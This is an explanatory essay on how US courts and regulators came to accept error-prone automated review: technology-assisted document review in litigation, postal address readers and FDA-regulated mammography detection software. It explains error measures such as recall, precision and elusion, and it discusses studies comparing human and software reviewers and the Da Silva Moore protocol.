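# How courts and regulators came to accept error-prone automated review

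## Three kinds of automated review and who had to accept them

Automated review is the use of software for sorting and checking that people used to do by looking at every item themselves. Lawyers use it to sort documents for lawsuits, postal services to read addresses, and radiologists to look for signs of disease in X-ray images. The software makes mistakes in all of these jobs. The people who let it in knew this and decided that they could live with the mistakes, but who had to make that decision differed a good deal from one field to the next. In the United States the main dates are these:

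- 1982: The Postal Service enters what it calls the age of automation with its first single-line optical character reader, a machine that reads the city, state and ZIP code line of an address and prints a barcode on the envelope, according to the Service's own paper *Distribution Technology in the Postal Service* (2003).
- 1998: The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approves the ImageChecker, the first program that marks suspicious places on a mammogram.
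- 2012: In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a federal court in New York approves software that learns to sort documents from lawyers' decisions. It was the first court to do so, by the account of Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026).
- 2020: The FDA moves mammogram-marking software into a less strict class of regulation, in a final order titled *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020).
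- 2025: The FDA issues a final order that puts software which both finds and characterizes lesions in the same class, as Carey reported in *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*.
- 2026: Courts begin to rule on document review by generative AI, in which a large language model follows a written prompt.

### A million emails in a lawsuit

Suppose one company sues another over a broken contract, and the defendant has a million emails that might relate to the dispute. Before trial, in a stage called discovery, each side may demand relevant documents from the other. The side making a request is the requesting party, and the side that must answer it is the producing party. Most of what they exchange is now "electronically stored information", or ESI, a term that entered the federal rules in 2006, as Grossman notes in *Vetting and Validation of AI Enabled Tools*. A document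 that falls within a request is *responsive*. Some responsive documents are also privileged (a client's confidential letters to a lawyer, for instance), and the producing party may withhold them. Someone therefore has to decide whether each email is responsive and whether it is privileged, a task lawyers call coding.

Doing all of this by eye is slow and expensive. In one case that Ahmadia and colleagues cite, handling 322,524 documents from beginning to end cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each. At that rate, our million emails would cost about $2.5 million. They also cite a 2012 RAND survey in which review made up about 73% of what litigants spent on producing electronic documents.

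Technology-assisted review (TAR), also called predictive coding, reduces how much lawyers have to read. Lawyers code part of the collection, and the software builds a model of the wording that goes with each decision and scores the unread documents. In the older form, TAR 1.0, the lawyers also code a separate "control set", which the software never trains on. Training stops when the model's predictions agree well enough with the lawyers' coding of that set, and the model then scores the whole collection. TAR 2.0 has no separate training stage. The model updates as reviewers read, and the documents most likely to be responsive can move to the front of the queue. Both versions end with a large set of documents set aside as not responsive, called the *discard set* or null set, most of which nobody will ever read.

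The producing party normally chooses its own review method. The two sides may settle the details in an ESI protocol, which is an agreement or court order on how they will search, review and hand over the material. If the requesting party thinks the result is incomplete, it can object, and a judge decides under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Rule 34 covers requests for documents. Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to material that is relevant, not privileged, and "proportional to the needs of the case", weighing factors such as the money at stake, the parties' resources, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Rule 26(g) requires a signature on the response, which certifies that it is not unreasonable. None of these rules sets an acceptable error rate. The requesting party had a strong motive to find fault with the software, and the judge had to decide whether its use was reasonable.

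### An envelope in a sorting plant

*Distribution Technology in the Postal Service* describes the address reader's two jobs. The reader first finds the block on the envelope that contains the destination address. If it picks the return address by mistake, the letter goes back to its sender. The reader then deciphers the print or handwriting inside that block. When both steps succeed, the machine prints a barcode on the envelope, and cheaper machines further along sort the letter by barcode alone. When the reader cannot make out the address, it sends an image to a Remote Encoding Center, where a person keys in what is needed. The early machines handled mainly print; most handwriting came later.

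Barcode sorters saved labor. Two operators could process up to 34,650 letters an hour with one, while the older letter sorters needed 17 operators to process about 30,000.

The Postal Service did not need a license from an outside regulator to use address readers. Congress oversaw the Service and congressional auditors reviewed its automation program, but the Service itself bought the machines, ran them and dealt with the letters they got wrong. Its engineering department put a dollar value on every improvement in the *read rate* (the share of mail the machine resolves) and every reduction in the *error rate* (the share it gets wrong), then paid suppliers for the gains they could demonstrate. Because the operator itself accepted the machines, the mail offers only weak support for persuading a regulator or a court. It is much better evidence of how an organization treats machine errors when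 it can put a dollar value on them.

### A mammogram in a screening clinic

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman who has no symptoms. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searches the image for patterns that may indicate cancer and marks each one. According to *Expanding Horizons*, the first product looked for clusters of at least three bright spots, which may be calcifications, and for larger masses with lines radiating from the center. The radiologist reads the images unaided, then looks at the marks and decides what to do about them. Giger, Chan and Boone (2008), in *History and status of CAD and quantitative image analysis*, compare the software to a spellchecker. They also distinguish detection software, which only points to a location, from diagnosis software, which also describes the lesion or estimates the chance that it is malignant. The FDA regulates the two as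 different types of device.

Here the gatekeeper is a regulator in the full sense, because a company may not sell such software in the United States until the FDA has let it through. How hard that is depends on the class of the device. FDA's *Regulatory Controls* sets out three:

- Class I, low to moderate risk. "General controls" apply, such as registration, record keeping and good manufacturing practice. Medical gloves are an example.
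- Class II, moderate to high risk. The FDA adds "special controls" written for the type of device, such as performance standards or labeling requirements. CT and MRI scanners belong here.
- Class III, high risk. The maker needs premarket approval.

Federal law automatically puts any type of device that was not on the market before May 28, 1976 into class III, the highest class, however harmless it may be. It stays there until the FDA reclassifies it or finds it equivalent to a device already in a lower class.

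There are three main routes to market. *Premarket approval*, the most demanding, requires the maker to submit clinical data supporting its claims for the device. In a *510(k)*, named after a section of the statute, the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. According to FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, most class II devices require a 510(k) and most class III devices require premarket approval.

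The *De Novo* route is for a device that has no predicate but does not need class III regulation. The FDA grants the request if general and special controls can give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness and if the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks, according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*. Competitors can then use the device as a predicate and need only a 510(k). At first, a maker could ask for De Novo review only after the FDA had found its device not equivalent to any predicate. Congress removed that requirement in 2012, according to FDA's *Device Classification Under Section 513(f)(2)(De Novo)*.

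The FDA first reviewed mammogram-marking software through premarket approval, its most demanding route, then moved it to the less demanding 510(k) process with a 2020 order. One of the special controls in that order requires test results showing that readers do better with the software than without it. The legal standard throughout is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which, like the rules of discovery, allows some error.

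### Counting right and wrong answers

Anyone who has to judge such a product needs to say how often it is wrong, and there are several ways to do so that give very different impressions. Take the million emails again and suppose that 50,000 of them are responsive. The software selects 80,000 and discards the rest. (The figures are invented, and in practice nobody knows them all; people estimate them from samples.)

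| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Selected | 40,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Discard set | 10,000 | 910,000 | 920,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 10,000 responsive emails in the discard set are misses, or false negatives. The 40,000 selected emails that are not responsive are false alarms, or false positives. The usual measures all come from dividing one number in the table by another:

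| Measure | What it is | Here |
|---|---|---:|
| Recall (medicine: sensitivity) | Share of responsive emails that the review finds: 40,000 of 50,000 | 80% |
| Precision (medicine: positive predictive value) | Share of selected emails that are responsive: 40,000 of 80,000 | 50% |
| Specificity | Share of non-responsive emails that the review passes over: 910,000 of 950,000 | 95.8% |
| Prevalence (law: richness) | Share of all emails that are responsive: 50,000 of 1,000,000 | 5% |
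| Elusion | Share of the discard set that is responsive: 10,000 of 920,000 | 1.1% |

Some studies combine recall and precision into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.62.

The list leaves out accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, because when the thing sought is rare, accuracy mostly measures how rare it is. The software got 950,000 of a million emails right, so its accuracy is 95%. A program that marked every email non-responsive would also be 95% accurate, because it would be right about the 950,000 non-responsive emails, but it would find none of the responsive ones.

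Breast cancer in screening is much rarer than that. A study by the radiologists Freer and Ulissey covered 12,860 screenings, by the count in Giger and colleagues, and its tally of lesions, as *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* gives it, was 49. A program that never marked anything would have been right about 99.6% of the time. (Lawyers sometimes say "accuracy" when they mean precision, which does not help.)

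Elusion can mislead in the same way. The review with an elusion of 1.1% missed one responsive email in five, though the low figure suggests it caught nearly everything. Ahmadia and colleagues give a starker example, a collection of a million documents in which 100,000 are responsive and the discard set holds 900,000. An elusion of 5% then means 45,000 missed responsive documents and a recall of only 55%. The two figures have different denominators, so subtracting elusion from 100% does not give recall.

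Precision and elusion also shift with prevalence, even if the software is no better or worse at telling the two kinds of email apart. With recall *r*, specificity *s* and prevalence *p*, the relation for precision is:

precision = *rp* / [*rp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)]

If recall stays at 80% and specificity at 95.8%, but only 5,000 of the million emails are responsive, the software finds 4,000 of them along with nearly 42,000 false alarms. Precision drops from 50% to about 9%, while elusion improves to 0.1%. A precision or elusion figure therefore means little without the prevalence.

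Recall and specificity also depend partly on a choice people make. Most such software gives each item a score, and people set the minimum score for selection. With a lower cut-off, the software finds more of what they want but also raises more false alarms. Medical researchers often plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible cut-off. The resulting receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve lets them compare two products without first agreeing on a cut-off.

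Mail sorting fits this scheme badly, because nearly every envelope has a destination and the machine does not have to find a few rare items among many. It reads the address correctly, reads it wrongly, or fails to read it. The share of its readings that are correct is a fair measure of an address reader, provided the read rate is reported with it.

### Who pays for a miss and who for a false alarm

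In a lawsuit, the two kinds of error harm opposite sides. A missed email harms the requesting party, which may never learn that the email exists, even if it would have decided the case. A false alarm burdens the producing party, whose lawyers must read the extra document, check it for privilege and perhaps hand it over. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that a review with 95% recall and 10% precision sweeps in nine useless documents for every responsive one. The producing party runs the software, so it has a reason to limit false alarms and stop early, which can leave its opponent with fewer of the responsive documents. This helps explain why so many disputes are about what remains in the discard set.

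When the machine cannot read an address, a Postal Service keyer spends a little time on it. A misread address is more expensive, because the letter arrives late or goes back to the sender and somebody has to handle it again. The delay hurts the customer, but the Service bears much of the expense, so it could compare the two errors in dollars and ask its suppliers for whichever improvement was worth more.

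In medicine the patient bears the worst of both kinds of error. *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2018), the FDA's proposal to change the devices' class, lists risks that include needless imaging and biopsies after a false positive, and a wrong diagnosis or delayed care after a false negative. A missed cancer is the more serious error for the woman concerned, but false alarms affect far more women. In Freer and Ulissey's study, radiologists working with CAD called back 7.7% of the women for further tests. (Radiologists call this the "recall rate", which is unrelated to recall in the table.) They called back about 990 women and found 49 cancers, so roughly nineteen women without cancer were called back for each cancer found.

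Many false marks never reach the patient. The radiologists in that study dismissed 97.4% of the software's marks, though this took some reading time. A woman at a screening clinic has no practical way to check for either kind of error herself, or to object to the software as an opposing lawyer can. She depends on the radiologist to overrule a bad mark and on the FDA to have asked for good evidence before the product went on sale.

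## Measuring the human reviewers first

A judge cannot tell from an error rate alone whether a review was good enough. A recall of 80% sounds poor to someone who assumes that lawyers reading every page find everything, but rather good to someone who thinks they find half. The judge could apply an *absolute standard*, which sets a required rate in advance for people and machines alike, such as finding 75% of the responsive documents, or a *comparative standard*, which requires only that the machine do no worse than the people it replaces.

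Courts have seldom set an absolute standard for discovery. In litigation against Uber in 2024, which Ahmadia and colleagues cite, the court ordered disclosure of recall but declined to name a percentage. Advocates of TAR relied on the comparative standard. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, put it plainly. Discovery has to be reasonable, not perfect. Having trained reviewers examine every document is reasonable, though often at an unreasonable cost. Software that performs as well should therefore count as reasonable too. Written out, the argument runs:

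1. The law accepts document review by people.
2. People doing this work make errors at a certain rate.
3. The software makes errors at no higher rate.
4. Therefore the law should accept the software.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that only the number of errors matters, which Roitblat and colleagues express as "all other things being equal."

The claim that the law accepts human review is itself open to question. Lawyers accepted it partly because they believed it was close to perfect, which the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, called a "myth" in 2007. If measurement shows that people miss half of what they are looking for, one could conclude that courts should stop accepting human review rather than start accepting equally bad software. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, point out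 that Rule 37(a)(4) treats an incomplete response as a failure to respond, so a human review that misses plainly responsive documents may itself be inadequate. Barnett and Godjevac, two e-discovery consultants, reported low agreement among teams that reviewed the same legal documents by hand, with no team clearly superior. They proposed improving manual review with statistical quality control and machine-learning tools rather than abandoning it.

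### Lawyers who thought they had found three quarters

Evidence that lawyers misjudge their own results predates TAR. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) studied the defense in a large corporate lawsuit. According to Roitblat and colleagues, the case concerned a San Francisco commuter train that failed to stop at the end of the line. The defense had stored just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, in STAIRS, an IBM program that finds every document containing chosen words.

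Two defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into queries. The lawyers required at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request. They read the results and asked for new searches as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had met the target.

Blair and Maron then took random samples from the parts of the unretrieved material where they expected to find relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that their searches had missed them. Recall averaged 20% across the 40 requests that the researchers scored. This was an upper limit, because the samples covered only part of the unretrieved material. Precision averaged 79%, which may help explain the lawyers' confidence, since most of the documents they saw while searching were relevant and they couldn't see what they had missed.

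The searches missed relevant documents partly because they required several words at once. A single common word could bring back thousands of documents, so the searchers added required words to shorten the list. A query with five required words finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of all five and the document contains all five. If each of those ten events has a probability of 0.7 and they are independent, the query finds 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, of the relevant documents.

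The study tested keyword search, and nobody in it read the whole collection, so it does not give us the human error rate needed for the argument. It did show that an experienced lawyer's confidence in a search is poor evidence of its recall. Its results also complicate the comparison between software and human review, because by 2010 lawyers commonly used keyword searches to reduce the number of documents before anyone started reading. Software could therefore improve on this practice and still fall short of a full manual review.

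### Doing the same review twice

Measuring how consistently people review documents requires paying for a full review and then having at least part of it done again. Roitblat and colleagues used a review that the telephone company Verizon had already paid for. When Verizon acquired its rival MCI, the Justice Department requested documents, and 225 attorneys reviewed 1.6 million items, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per document.

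About two years later, two new teams of five experienced reviewers each read the same random sample of 5,000 documents, without knowing how the attorneys had coded them. Two companies also ran their classification software on the collection. The researchers did not claim to know which documents were truly responsive. They asked whether the software agreed with the original review at least as well as a second human team did. The table treats the original review as if it were correct:

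| | Recall | Precision | Overall agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human Team A | 48.8% | 19.7% | 75.6% |
| Human Team B | 53.9% | 18.3% | 72.0% |
| System C | 45.8% | 27.1% | 83.2% |
| System D | 52.7% | 29.5% | 83.6% |

The human teams and the software each found only about half of the documents the attorneys had marked responsive, but the software selected fewer that the attorneys had rejected. Overall agreement has the same weakness as accuracy, since a program that rejected every document would have scored about 90%. Roitblat and colleagues also used measures that correct for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The software again did at least as well as the human teams, whose kappa with each other was only 0.24.

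The measured error rate of human reviewers depends heavily on whose judgment counts as correct. The two new teams each found about half of the documents that the original attorneys had marked relevant, but the original attorneys may have been wrong in many of these disagreements. The study offers a second reference standard, because a senior Verizon litigator (Oot himself) settled the 1,487 documents on which the two teams disagreed. When Grossman and Cormack rescored the teams against this standard, Team A's recall rose from 48.8% to 77.1% and Team B's from 53.9% to 83.6%, although neither team had changed a decision. The second standard favors the teams, since it counts them as right whenever they agreed with each other.

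That also weakens the finding about the software, which Grossman and Cormack considered inconclusive because the software's advantage was small compared with the difference between the two reference standards. Scoring both systems against the litigator's rulings would have been unfair, because one of them had used those rulings in its own classification. The study is decent evidence that the software could stand in for a second human team, but it cannot show that either was good.

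### The 2009 TREC comparison

Grossman and Cormack had a more carefully built reference standard from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives research teams the same documents and questions and scores what they find. TREC's Legal Track began in 2006. *An Uncommon Task* (2022), a history of how lawyers and researchers worked together there, reports that the work led some of the lawyers to suspect that human review was more flawed than their profession acknowledged.

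In 2009 eleven teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company. The organizers supplied a mock complaint and seven requests for documents. For each request a senior lawyer, called the Topic Authority, decided what counted as responsive and answered the teams' questions. Law students and lawyers employed by professional review companies then coded a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. Teams could appeal coding decisions to the Topic Authority, whose ruling was final.

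The organizers needed this human coding to score the teams. Grossman and Cormack used the final rulings to score the human coders too, and estimated how the coders would have done on the entire collection. They compared the coders with two TAR teams on five requests. The legal search company H5 handled the request about document destruction, and the University of Waterloo handled the other four.

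| Request | TAR recall | Manual recall | TAR precision | Manual precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Prepay" transactions | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Document destruction | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
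| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

Members of the TAR teams read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection for each request. Their advantage in average precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the one in average recall was not statistically significant.

The law students' precision on the first request was only 5% in large part because few documents were responsive to it. By the study's figures, only about 2,500 of the 836,165 documents were responsive, and the students correctly rejected nearly 96% of the nonresponsive ones (their specificity).

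To test whether reviewers had missed documents by mistake or over a difference of opinion, Grossman and Cormack examined 211 documents that professional reviewers had rejected but that a TAR team had found and the Topic Authority had ruled responsive. They classed 65% as inarguable errors. In one case, a reviewer had coded an email as unrelated to document destruction, although its writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. They attributed another 31% to misreadings of what the request covered and considered only 4% debatable. However, they did the classifying themselves and looked only at disagreements in which the Topic Authority had sided with the TAR team.

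There are good reasons not to read too much into the comparison:

- **The choice of teams.** Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that they picked two of the eleven teams because these were the likeliest to show that TAR can beat manual review. Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry himself. They adjusted their significance test for having picked two teams out of eleven, but that only guards against a lucky result. It does not make the two teams typical. Across all 24 submissions to the 2009 task, recall averaged 41.4% and precision 51.3%.
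- **The number of requests.** The advantage in recall comes from just two requests, those about forecasts and document destruction. On the other three, the manual reviewers' recall averaged 78.2% and the TAR teams' 73.7%.
- **The human share of the work.** People at Waterloo had looked at every document that the team submitted. Some of the precision credited to TAR therefore belongs to human readers who threw out the software's false alarms.
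- **The appeals.** The manual coders could not appeal, so appeals could only change the reference standard at their expense. This can matter a good deal. In the previous year's exercise the Topic Authorities upheld about 80% of 966 appeals, according to Roitblat and colleagues, and one team's recall rose by almost half, to 62.4%.

In reply to the last point, Grossman and Cormack say that some of the manual coders' errors were never appealed and so counted as correct. They add that the manual coders probably benefited from having more detailed instructions than the TAR teams and a sample richer in responsive documents than the full collection. These are fair points, but we can't tell from the study how far the biases cancel out.

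The comparison shows that a skilled team using TAR can match or beat a manual review while reading a small fraction of the documents, but not that an ordinary team with an ordinary product will. Lawyers did not always make this distinction. *Search, Forward*, an article about replacing manual review and keyword search, overstates the findings of both this study and the Verizon one when it says they "clearly demonstrate" that computerized searches are at least as accurate as manual review.

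### How disagreement limits measured recall

The reference standard in all three studies was somebody's opinion. A biopsy can often settle whether a suspicious spot was cancer, but no later event shows whether an email was responsive.

Researchers measure agreement between two reviewers by their *overlap*, also called the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents both select divided by the number at least one selects. If one reviewer selects documents W, X, Y and Z and another selects V, W and X, they share two out of five, an overlap of 40%. Grossman and Cormack calculated an overlap of about 16% between the original Verizon review and each of the new teams. They also cite a study by the information scientist Ellen Voorhees, in which pairs of professional assessors had overlaps of 42% to 49%. Even a state archivist who judged the same material twice was not wholly consistent, with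 overlaps of 60% to 81% reported in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026).

An example shows how this affects recall. Two equally competent lawyers, Ann and Ben, review the same 1,000 documents. Each marks 100 as responsive, but only 60 documents appear in both sets.

- Their overlap is 60 out of 140, or 43%.
- If Ann's coding is the reference standard, Ben's recall is 60%. If Ben's is, Ann's recall is 60%.
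- Software that learns from Ben and copies him perfectly also scores 60% against Ann, though it has not made a single mistake by Ben's lights.
- If the software finds only 80 of Ben's 100 documents, and its misses are random, it will find about 48 of Ann's. Its measured recall is then 48%, when it has missed only a fifth of what Ben taught it to look for.

When two reviewers select equally many documents, recall and precision both equal 2*J*/(1 + *J*), where *J* is the overlap. An overlap of 43% gives recall and precision of 60%, and an overlap of 49% gives 66%. Voorhees concluded that about 65% recall at 65% precision was a "practical upper bound" for any search system, since people did no better when measured against each other.

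The two TAR teams in 2009 nevertheless averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision. The limit applies when one person's judgment guides the search and another's scores it, but at TREC the teams could ask the Topic Authority what counted as responsive, and the same person later ruled on their appeals. The limit applies again when a separate group makes the final decisions. In a 2026 case study by the law firm Redgrave, junior reviewers made those decisions and the process reached 64% recall when scored against an outside expert. Cormack and Grossman calculate that this was the highest recall possible given how often the reviewers and the expert disagreed.

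Disagreement between reviewers is a serious problem for an absolute standard. A demand for 80% recall may be easy or impossible to meet, depending on who does the scoring. The comparative standard is less affected, because disagreement lowers the scores of people and software alike. General search research supports this. In a test reported in *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), new people judged the documents in a 2019 TREC collection, and the ranking of the search systems stayed the same. However, some systems scored much worse under the new judgments, and some had already reached the level of the human judges. Once software agrees with an expert as often as another expert would, scoring it against one person's coding can no longer show whether it is getting better or merely learning that person's habits.

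### Scattered misses and systematic ones

Suppose the software has passed the comparison, and both it and the human reviewers find 80% of the responsive emails. Equal rates make them equally good under the argument, but their actual quality also depends on which emails each one misses.

Ten emails might show that the defendant knew about a fault in its product. If recall is 80% and the misses are scattered at random, the chance of missing all ten is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. The other side will almost certainly get some of them and can then ask for more. But if the ten emails refer to the fault in some unusual way that the software has not learned to recognize, it may miss all ten, even though recall over the whole collection is still 80%.

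Something like this happened in the lawsuit Blair and Maron studied. The searches looked for the word "accident", which people used when they wrote critically about it. Those who had been personally involved, and were perhaps to blame, tended to write of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", so the searches were prone to miss the letters that might have mattered most. Modern software relies on more than a few chosen words, so it need not fail in this way, but any model applies what it has learned, including its mistakes, to the whole collection. Mammography software could similarly miss cancers by repeatedly overlooking one kind of tumor.

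Human reviewers also make systematic errors. Roitblat and colleagues distinguish random variation, which comes from tiredness or distraction, from systematic variation, which comes from how a reviewer understands the task. The 31% of errors that Grossman and Cormack attribute to misreading the request are largely systematic. One example was an automatic warning that an employee's mailbox was nearly full and that unneeded items should be deleted. The Topic Authority had ruled such messages responsive to the request about document destruction. A reviewer who thinks otherwise will probably reject every one. Sharing the work among many people limits the damage. The 225 attorneys in the Verizon review handled an average of about 7,100 items each. One person's misreading would therefore have affected a small part of the collection, but a misreading in the written instructions would have affected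 all of it, much as a flaw in a model does.

Equal error rates therefore don't make software an equal substitute for human reviewers. One also has to know whether its misses cluster around a subject, a group of people or a type of document that matters to the case. Systematic errors are easier to correct, however. Roitblat and colleagues argue that software can reproduce a lawyer's systematic judgments, including a preference for a broad or narrow reading of a request. By the same reasoning, a lawyer who discovers a systematic error can retrain the model and run it over the whole collection again, whereas correcting a tired reviewer's scattered mistakes requires someone to reread the documents. But the lawyer has to discover the error first, and even a motivated lawyer may not. The lawyers in the 1985 study were preparing their own defense and had every reason to look for missing documents,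 yet they were astonished to learn how many there were.

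## How courts came to judge the process instead of demanding an error rate

The studies of human reviewers gave judges a reason to allow software in general, but they could not show that a particular legal team had used it well. The American judges who took up the question between 2012 and 2016 mostly required a reasonable search rather than proof of a specific error rate or score, such as 80% recall. The other side could come back to court if the results looked incomplete. Much then depends on how the producing party searches, because people make choices at nearly every step of TAR.

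### Training a model and choosing a cut-off

TAR software begins by indexing the collection, which means building a profile of the language in each document. In TAR 1.0, the older form, the work then runs like this:

1. Lawyers draw a random sample, code it and set it aside as the control set. It gives them a first estimate of prevalence.
2. They code a separate training set. Its first batch, the seed set, may be another random sample, documents they found with keyword searches, or a mixture.
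3. The software works out which features of the language go with each coding decision and gives every document a score, often from 0 to 100.
4. The lawyers compare the software's predictions for the control set with their own coding of it. If recall or precision is poor, they code more training documents and run the software again.
5. When extra rounds no longer help much, they pick a cut-off score. Reviewers usually read the documents above it, and those below it become the discard set.

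Some lawyers add a last check of the documents that the software has coded as nonresponsive. When the mining company Rio Tinto sued its rival Vale, its lawyers planned to sample these documents and resume training the software if they had to overturn too many of its decisions. They described the plan in a letter that the magistrate judge, Andrew Peck (2015), attached to his opinion in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A*.

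The same model can deliver almost any level of recall, depending on the cut-off. In *Dynamo Holdings*, a tax case, the software scored about 406,000 documents, and the company using it gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a table of options. These are four of the seven, from a blog post titled *Understanding Dynamo Holdings Predictive Coding* (2016):

| Recall target | Documents above the cut-off | Responsive ones expected | Documents per responsive one |
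|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65% | 52,336 | 8,712 | 6.0 |
| 75% | 69,781 | 9,801 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 122,116 | 10,527 | 11.6 |
| 95% | 174,091 | 12,705 | 13.7 |

Raising recall from 75% to 80% would have added 52,335 documents to gain 726 responsive ones, or 72 documents for each. A party can always reach 100% recall by handing over everything, so we can learn little about the model from high recall alone.

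In TAR 2.0, the software retrains and reorders the unread documents as reviewers work, and the lawyers choose which kind of document comes up next. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that lawyers see important material early if they ask for the documents most likely to be responsive, but the model may improve faster if they ask for those whose classification is least certain. Reviewers who take the most likely documents first normally continue until new batches contain few responsive ones, so they have to decide when to stop rather than where to set a cut-off. The seed set matters much less than in TAR 1.0 because the model keeps learning from every later decision.

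### *Da Silva Moore* and its protocol

A court first approved TAR in a sex discrimination case. Five women sued the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL, alleging that the company confined women to junior jobs and paid them less than men. MSL had about three million emails to search and wanted to use predictive coding. The dispute went to Peck, whose article *Search, Forward* had recommended the technology four months before his ruling. At the first conference, he joked that MSL's lawyer must have been delighted to learn who had the case.

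In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe & MSL Group*, Judge Peck wrote in a footnote that the parties had agreed MSL could use predictive coding and that he had ruled on their disputes about how. He was correcting blogs that reported he had ordered the parties to use it. The plaintiffs' technical consultants called themselves "big proponents" of computer-assisted review. But the plaintiffs' agreement was limited, since they signed the final protocol while objecting to it "in its entirety" and complained that the court had largely rejected their version.

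One quarrel was over how much MSL would have to read. The company proposed to review and produce only the 40,000 highest-scoring emails, at about $5 each, or $200,000 in all. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody could yet know how many important emails would rank below the 40,000th. The protocol he approved instead worked like this:

- **Initial sample.** MSL's lawyers coded 2,399 emails drawn at random. A sample of this size estimates a share of the whole collection to within two percentage points, at 95% confidence.
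- **Seed set.** To these they added emails that they had picked by judgment or found with keywords, including 4,000 from the plaintiffs' own list of keywords. Senior attorneys did the coding.
- **Training.** There would be seven rounds, with lawyers checking at least 500 of the software's suggestions in each. MSL could stop sooner if a round changed the number of emails predicted to be relevant by less than 5% and turned up no new "hot" (highly relevant) ones.
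- **Final sample.** The lawyers would then code another 2,399 emails, drawn from the discard set.
- **Production.** Lawyers would read every email that the software had selected before handing any over. If there were more than 40,000, MSL could ask the court for relief.

MSL also agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged email it coded along the way, including the irrelevant ones. The plaintiffs could dispute the coding and, if necessary, take the dispute to Peck. He warned that if the software's results had not stabilized after seven rounds, he might order another round or two, or "five or 500".

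The protocol did not say how many relevant emails the final sample could contain before the review failed. The plaintiffs said that without such a limit the court was "simply kicking the can down the road." Their *Plaintiff Objections* (2013) also quoted MSL's lawyer as telling the court that "there is no science to it," referring to one of the method's numbers.

Peck replied that he could not sensibly set a limit in advance. He did not yet know how many relevant emails the review would produce, what it would cost, or whether the case would become a class action. A simple count of missed emails would also ignore their content. One "hot" email in the final sample might mean retraining the software, while several that added nothing new might not matter.

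Peck gave five reasons for allowing predictive coding: the parties' agreement, the three million documents, the method's superiority to the alternatives, the need to keep costs in proportion, and the openness of MSL's process. The claim of superiority rested partly on the studies by Roitblat and colleagues and by Grossman and Cormack, which he overstated as he had in *Search, Forward*. His case against keyword searches was stronger, since he could cite the 20% recall that Blair and Maron had measured and the 165,208 hits that the word "training" alone returned in MSL's emails. The comparison with keywords mattered most because he considered it too expensive to have people read all three million emails.

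### Expert evidence and the lawyer's signature

The plaintiffs also argued that MSL's method had to pass the test for expert evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, a trial judge must keep unreliable expert testimony from the jury. The judge may consider, among other things, a technique's known or potential error rate. If the argument had succeeded, MSL might have had to supply an error rate, which its protocol lacked.

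Peck answered that the test governs evidence at trial, and that MSL was not asking a jury to believe its software. Whether an email was admissible would depend on the email itself, for instance on whether it was a business record, and not on how the lawyers had found it. That is a good answer for the emails MSL hands over, but not for those it fails to find, which neither the plaintiffs nor the jury will ever see. In *Search, Forward*, however, Peck had written that if someone challenged predictive coding in his court, he would care less about the science inside the "black box" than about whether it had found responsive documents with reasonably high recall and precision.

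The plaintiffs' other argument concerned Rule 26(g), under which at least one attorney of record must sign each discovery response in his or her own name. They said that the ruling gave MSL's lawyers unlawful "cover", because the rule made them certify that the production was "complete" and "correct". The rule does contain those words, but they apply to initial disclosures, the information that a party must volunteer because it may use it to support its own case. A lawyer who signs a response to the other side's requests certifies something different. To the best of the lawyer's knowledge, after "a reasonable inquiry", the response:

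- follows the rules, or rests on a serious argument for changing the law;
- has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome or expensive, given the needs of the case, the amount in controversy and the importance of the issues.

By signing, the lawyer therefore vouches for their inquiry and good faith but does not promise any particular recall. Peck added that with over three million emails, no lawyer using any method could honestly certify completeness. But a lawyer can sign sincerely and still be badly wrong. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study, for example, stated in writing that they had found 75% of the relevant documents.

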